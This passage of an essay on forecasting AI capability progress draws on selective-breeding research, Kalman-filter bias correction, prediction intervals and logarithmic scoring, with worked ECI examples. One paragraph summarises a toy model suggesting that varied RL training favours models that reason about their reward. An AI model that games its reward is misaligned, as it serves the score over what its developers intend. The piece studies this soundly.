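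The length of the run matters so much because a large speedup can require a very large improvement in algorithmic efficiency. In the simplest model, the pace of progress is proportional to A^((r−1)/r), where A is algorithmic efficiency. Ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold speedup. To reach 20 times the starting pace, efficiency must improve by a factor of 20⁶, or 64 million, if r is 1.2, but only 20², or 400, if r is 2.

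Full automation would speed up research at the start, leaving less acceleration for the feedback loop to supply. If automation tripled the pace, the loop would have to increase it only by a further factor of 6.7. At an r of 1.2, that would still require an efficiency improvement of about 88,000-fold, and the available improvements might run out first.

Kokotajlo's forecast therefore needs r to be well above 1 or, if r is only slightly above 1, either useful labor that grows much faster than efficiency or room for enormous further improvement on roughly the same hardware. METR's assessment raises the probability of early automation, but its published evidence cannot distinguish an r of 0.9 from one of 1.2 or 2. Erdil seems right that this evidence is too weak to put the probability of an explosion above one half.

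## Forecasting with interactions and feedback: what carries over from breeding

A forecaster who can't tell whether r is above 1 can still forecast next year's AI progress. A feedback loop completes only a few rounds in a year, so that year's progress depends mostly on the current pace and the chance that it changes. Breeders have long had to allow for both, and their ways of handling errors carry over to AI better than their formulas do.

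### What breeding and AI have in common

Forecasters in both fields estimate how strongly performance responded to effort under past conditions, then apply that estimate to new conditions. Leng used the previous decade's realized heritability, and anyone who extends the ECI line uses 14 points a year. The closest parallel to AI is a wild population that observers do not control, like the Soay sheep. *The Missing Response to Selection in the Wild* describes long-term surveys of such populations, some with 70 years of data. The predicted response was usually missing, often in traits for which researchers had found both genetic variation and selection. AI capability has kept rising, but the surveys show that a long record helps little when observers have misjudged the causes.

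A measured trait also has several causes, and the relationships among them can change. Zhang (2026), in *Tolerance measured at one developmental stage mispredicts climate resilience*, studied families of clams in seawater as acidic as scientists expect by the end of the century. Families whose larvae tolerated it well tended to do badly after metamorphosis, with a correlation of −0.53. In ordinary seawater, the same families showed no relationship between the two stages. A forecaster using only data from ordinary seawater would have missed the negative correlation. A forecaster of AI might make a similar mistake by relying on an old relationship between pretraining loss and benchmark scores.

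Independent replicates are scarce in both fields. Yoo had six lines of flies, enough to show how differently lines can respond to the same selection. AI has only a handful of leading developers, and they hire each other's staff, buy similar chips and copy each other's methods. If five developers' yearly departures from trend had a correlation of 0.7, their average would be about as informative as 1.3 independent records. Agreement among developers is therefore weak evidence that a trend will last.

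### New variation and changing tests

Robertson's limit of 2NₑR₀ assumes that selection uses up a fixed stock of variation. AI developers keep inventing new methods, so the formula has no direct use in AI. Inventing a method is more like mutation or a cross with new stock, but researchers look for improvements deliberately and can combine ideas from different companies at once. Progress could still plateau for other reasons, such as a shortage of computation for experiments. The running mice also stopped improving while they still had heritable variation.

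Within a single training run, it is less clear how much variation is new. If RL only makes existing behaviors more common, pretraining limits what it can achieve. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) tests this with an artificial task in which a model rewrites strings of symbols. The researchers knew exactly what the pretraining data contained and could check every step the model wrote. They pretrained it on chains of basic rewrites and then rewarded only correct final answers. After RL, the model solved held-out problems, and the paper describes how new strategies emerged.

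By contrast, in the arithmetic experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, RL failed when pretraining had included almost nothing from a context. Both results make sense if RL can build new procedures from parts the model already has but struggles when those parts are missing. Both experiments used small, controlled tasks, so a forecaster can't use them to determine where the limit lies for a leading model.

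Breeders can count bristles the same way for 89 generations, but AI developers replace benchmarks once models approach the maximum score. An index can link old and new benchmarks through models tested on both, but an error in that link would shift every later score and could look like a break in the trend. A forecast of the ECI should therefore specify which version of the index it predicts.

### How closely training resembles selection

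Selective breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers choose both the tasks and the behavior they reward. Dog breeders chose dogs that behaved well in the settings where people kept them, rather than selecting for reproductive success in general. By the same logic, models should improve most on the kinds of tasks developers train them on.

The mechanisms of breeding and AI training differ more. Breeders choose among whole animals and depend on chance for new variants. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect performance and adjusts all the weights together. There is no population of competing models that reproduce. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) considers whether circuits, groups of weights that work together, could be the units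 of selection inside a network. The predictions from this approach depend heavily on how one defines a circuit.

The two processes do share some mathematics. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an equation that divides any change in a population's average into two parts:

change in average = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is an individual's trait value, w is its reproductive success relative to the average, and Δz is its offspring's average trait value minus its own. The first term is the selection differential, S. In the flock from the earlier examples, S is 10 and the response is 3, so the second term is −7, the part of the parents' advantage that their offspring do not inherit.

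Frank rewrites this as a rule that also covers gradient descent and most other learning algorithms:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is the slope of performance with respect to a trait or weight. The metric determines how far a given force moves that trait or weight, and the bias covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps. Frank stresses that this is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It holds whatever happens, so forecasters can't use it to predict how large next year's force or metric will be. Breeders can forecast with the breeder's equation only because they also assume that heritability will stay roughly the same.

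In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) use learning theory to analyze selection as a way for a population to learn about its environment. They derive limits on the efficiency of this process and test them in experiments. These limits don't provide a rate of progress for AI either.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is closer in aim to selection theory. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common during RL. A simple case shows how similar the mathematics of RL and selection can be, and where they differ.

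Suppose a model checks its work in a share p of its attempts, and checking raises its expected score by d. If attempts reproduced in proportion to their scores, p would change at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)d. Biologists call this replicator dynamics. In the simplest form of RL, a gradient step changes the log-odds of checking by an amount proportional to p(1 − p)d. Converting log-odds back to a share multiplies this by p(1 − p) again, so p changes at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]²d. In Frank's terms, the two processes apply the same force, d, through different metrics.

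| Share of attempts that use the strategy | Speed under selection | Speed under simple gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.0016 |

The speeds are relative to those at 50 percent. A strategy that grows from 1 to 50 percent spends about 88 percent of that time getting from 1 to 10 percent, compared with 52 percent under selection. A useful strategy can therefore seem to make no progress for most of a training run and then spread quickly, without any change in its advantage. Practical training methods rescale their steps, so the delay in real models may be much shorter.

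*Physics of RL* develops a toy model that resembles replicator dynamics but lets a strategy's advantage change. The AI being trained gets better at a strategy with use, and what it learns on one task partly transfers to others. This leads to the hypothesis that more varied RL favors reasoning about the reward, since such reasoning can help on many tasks. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that skill gained without reasoning about the reward never helps a model that does reason about it.

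These models describe a single training run, but the ECI tracks the best AI models from many runs. Developers compare results and then decide which methods to keep. That choice resembles breeding, so capability forecasters can learn more from breeders' forecasting records than from the mathematical similarity between selection and gradient descent.

### Learning from the formula's own errors

If a formula repeatedly errs in the same direction, its past errors can improve the next forecast. *Is evolution predictable?* (Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad, 2020) tested the breeder's equation on simulated teeth. A model of tooth growth determined how genes affected each tooth's shape, so small genetic changes could have disproportionate effects. The equation's errors often lasted for many generations. In one simulation they were large until generation 23. In another they became large at generation 10,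 when further genetic changes produced teeth without side cusps and the population could not get closer to its target shape.

Two years later they proposed a correction, in *A method to predict the response to directional selection*. They add a bias term, b, to the breeder's equation:

predicted change = breeder's equation + b

They estimate b with a Kalman filter, which combines a running estimate with noisy measurements. The simplest estimate would be the last generation's error, but much of that error comes from drift and measurement noise, which will not recur, so subtracting all of it could make the next forecast worse.

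The filter keeps two running estimates, the current rate of change and the bias. Each generation, it compares the last measured change and the new prediction from the breeder's equation with what its estimates imply, then moves the estimates part of the way toward the new data. How far they move depends on ρ, the ratio of real change in the underlying quantities to noise in the measurements. To choose ρ, Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad rerun the filter over a window of recent generations with different values and keep the value that would have forecast best.

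Suppose the breeder's equation predicts a gain of 3 every generation, but the flock gains only 1.5. With ρ fixed at 1, their equations give these forecasts:

| Generation | Breeder's equation | Last measured gain | Estimated bias | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | none yet | 0 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.30 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.07 | 1.93 |

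The filter adjusts slowly because a shortfall could be noise, so the first one changes the forecast only slightly. With ρ at 0.1, the forecast for generation 2 would fall only to 2.99. Even at the higher value of ρ, the filter has corrected only about 70 percent of the error after three measured shortfalls. Someone forecasting AI capabilities who updated every six months would take a year and a half to correct that much after a sudden trend break.

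Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad tested the filter on the wings of fruit flies. They kept three selected lines and an unselected control for 20 generations, measuring 200 flies per line in each generation. In the selected lines, they bred from the half whose wings were closest to a target shape. The filter outperformed both the breeder's equation and forecasts from realized heritability. It beat the breeder's equation even when the filter used rough genetic estimates from a few generations of the control line and the equation used much more precise estimates. Estimating the bias as a plain average of recent errors gave results more than 23 percent worse than the filter's.

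They also ran the method on 32 simulations of tooth evolution, each lasting 30 generations. The filter helped most when the genetic estimates were out of date or left out traits under selection. When they updated the estimates every generation and measured selection without error, the filter did not reduce the typical error, because its uncertainty was sometimes larger than the bias it was meant to correct.

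Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad defined the true change in the fly wings by fitting a smooth curve to all 20 generations, which probably favors the filter because it assumes gradual change. When they compared the forecasts with the unsmoothed measurements, the filter's accumulated errors were still closer to zero. They only tested forecasts one generation ahead, under steady selection in one direction, so the results don't show how well the filter works over ten generations.

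The filter also needs a reasonable formula to correct. Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad describe a study that forecast changes in stick insects from past changes alone. The forecasts succeeded for a trait under a well-understood form of selection and failed for one under a more complex form. The breeder's equation also uses the strength of selection in the current generation. Similarly, an AI forecaster could use developers' plans for computation and staff as well as past scores.

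### How wide the interval should be

The filter improves the central forecast, but a forecaster also needs to know how far off it could be. In *Quantitative assessment of observed versus predicted responses to selection*, Pelabon, Albertsen and colleagues (2021) derived prediction intervals that include errors in the genetic estimates and the effects of sampling a limited number of parents. They selected floral traits up and down for four rounds in two closely related species of *Dalechampia*. The intervals were wide and the responses stayed within them, but a combined analysis found that responses in both species were smaller than predicted and differed between the upward and downward directions. They conclude that drift is probably the largest source of uncertainty in plant experiments of typical size.

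In the flock, such an interval widens each generation for two reasons. The additive variance is 30 and the effective size is 20, so drift adds about 30/20 = 1.5 to the variance of the average each generation. If the heritability estimate of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.05 and S is 10, an estimate that is off by one standard error also adds an error of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 each generation, always in the same direction.

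| Generations | Predicted gain | Standard deviation from drift | Standard deviation from heritability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5.8 to 18.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 17.6 to 42.4 |

Drift matters more at first, but its effects partly cancel over time, while an error in the heritability estimate accumulates. The two matter equally at six generations. In AI, the timing of a single large release can strongly affect a one-year forecast but matters much less over five years, when an error in the estimated slope matters more.

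Even these intervals assume that the formula is right, but it was wrong for the medaka that Le Rouzic and colleagues selectively bred. A forecaster therefore needs to allow separately for the chance that the trend changes.

### Building the forecast

The baseline forecast is the trend, adjusted for known changes in inputs. Suppose the ECI has risen by 14 points a year while training computation grew fourfold a year, and computation accounts for half of the gain. If computation will only double next year, its contribution falls from 7 to 3.5 points and the baseline from 14 to 10.5.

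The next step is to check this same method's past errors. Suppose four half-year forecasts missed by +1, −0.5, +2 and +0.5 points, where a plus sign means the ECI rose more than forecast. The average error is 0.75, with a standard error of 0.52. If lasting biases are typically about 0.5 points in the forecaster's experience, the average error should get a weight of roughly one-half. The correction is then about 0.36 points per half-year, or 0.7 a year. Todd's finding that most people underestimated AI progress doesn't justify a larger correction, because those errors came from other forecasters using other methods.

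It can help to forecast the components separately, as Leng did with the germ's size and oil content, if someone has measured them and knows something about their limits. The ECI's two components might be the gains from pretraining and the gains from RL and long reasoning. The forecaster also needs to consider how the errors in the two forecasts are related. Suppose each forecast has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 5.7. If their correlation is −0.8, because developers move people and chips between the two components, the total's standard deviation is 2.5. Zhang's clam results are a reason not to trust such a correlation fully under new conditions.

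Interactions belong in the forecast when someone has tested the improvements both separately and together, as Patel and Han did with recipes and data. On a logarithmic scale, for improvements A and B,

log(combined gain) = log(gain from A) + log(gain from B) + interaction

If two improvements give gains of 2x and 3x separately and 4.5x together, their interaction is log(4.5/6), which is negative. A forecaster can reasonably apply that figure to similar models, but not to ones trained with a million times more computation. Ten improvements have 45 possible pairs, and most will have no data. A forecaster can represent those interactions more honestly by widening the forecast interval than by making 45 guesses.

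Finally, the forecaster should estimate the chance of a plateau or an acceleration. If a three-year record contains one lasting trend break, and breaks occur at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one in the next year is about 28 percent. But one event is very little evidence, and a 95 percent confidence interval for this chance runs from about 1 to 84 percent. The forecaster therefore also needs other information, such as whether a developer is using up a backlog of improvements or whether AI is speeding up research.

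### A one-year forecast for the ECI

Suppose the forecaster settles on three outcomes for the next year. The odds are made up.

| Outcome | Gain in ECI points | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-plateau | +5 | 15% | 0.75 |
| Current trend | +14 | 50% | 7.00 |
| Acceleration | +28 | 35% | 9.80 |

The median is +14, because the cumulative probability passes one-half within the current-trend scenario. The mean is higher, at about +17.6, because an acceleration would exceed the trend by 14 points, while a near-plateau would fall only 9 points below it.

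| Odds of +5, +14 and +28 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, 50%, 35% | +14 | +17.6 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | +14 | +15.3 |
| 35%, 50%, 15% | +14 | +13.0 |
| 15%, 30%, 55% | +28 | +20.4 |
| 55%, 30%, 15% | +5 | +11.2 |

Moving 10 percentage points of probability from the current trend to acceleration raises the mean by 1.4 points, while moving them to the near-plateau lowers it by 0.9. The median stays the same until either acceleration or the near-plateau reaches 50 percent probability, then jumps because the forecast uses only three values. If each outcome instead has a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 3 points, the median under the original odds is about +15.6, and 80 percent of the probability lies between about +6 and +30.

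The timing of a change in pace matters about as much as its probability. If the pace doubles on the first day of the year, the ECI gains 28 points that year, 14 more than it would have without the change. If the pace doubles halfway through the year, the ECI gains 21. If changes are equally likely to begin at any time in the year, the average gain is 21 points for an acceleration and 9.5 for a near-plateau, and the overall mean falls from 17.6 to about 15.8.

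Which figure to use depends on the decision. A company that must prepare new safeguards before the ECI rises by 20 points cares about the 35 percent chance of an acceleration, which it can't learn from the median or the mean.

### When added terms only fit noise

Every adjustment adds some error. If past errors have a standard deviation of s and a forecaster averages n of them, the correction has a standard error of s/√n. Applying the whole correction helps, on average, only if the true bias is larger than that. With s at 2 points and four past forecasts, the uncorrected trend is the better forecast unless the bias exceeds 1 point. The error added by adjusting is also why the Kalman filter did not reduce the typical error when the breeder's equation had accurate, current data.

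Interactions are harder to estimate than separate effects. Suppose researchers train one model for each of the four combinations of old and new data with an old and a new recipe, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across identical runs. The average effect of the new data then has a standard error of 1 point, but the interaction has a standard error of 2, so an estimated interaction of 2 points could easily be noise. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect requires four times as many runs.

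The best protection is to test each added correction or interaction on data that played no part in choosing it, as Epoch AI did in its six-month forecasting tests. If it does not reduce the errors, the forecaster should leave it out. Estimates of the odds of a trend break need a different test, because most short periods contain no break.

Forecasters can score those odds with the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better. We can compare the forecast above with a narrower one that gives 10, 80 and 10 percent to the same three outcomes.

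| What happens | Score for 15%, 50%, 35% | Score for 10%, 80%, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Near-plateau | 1.90 | 2.30 |
| Current trend | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Acceleration | 1.05 | 2.30 |

The narrower forecast scores better in any year when the trend continues, even if the wider forecast's odds are correct. If those odds are correct, the wider forecast has a better expected score by about 0.26 a year, but the difference varies so much that showing this reliably would take about 35 independent forecasts, or 35 years of annual forecasts of one index. Forecasting several measures every few months would produce scores faster, but a single change in how developers train their models could affect all of them, so 35 such forecasts would provide much less evidence than 35 independent ones.
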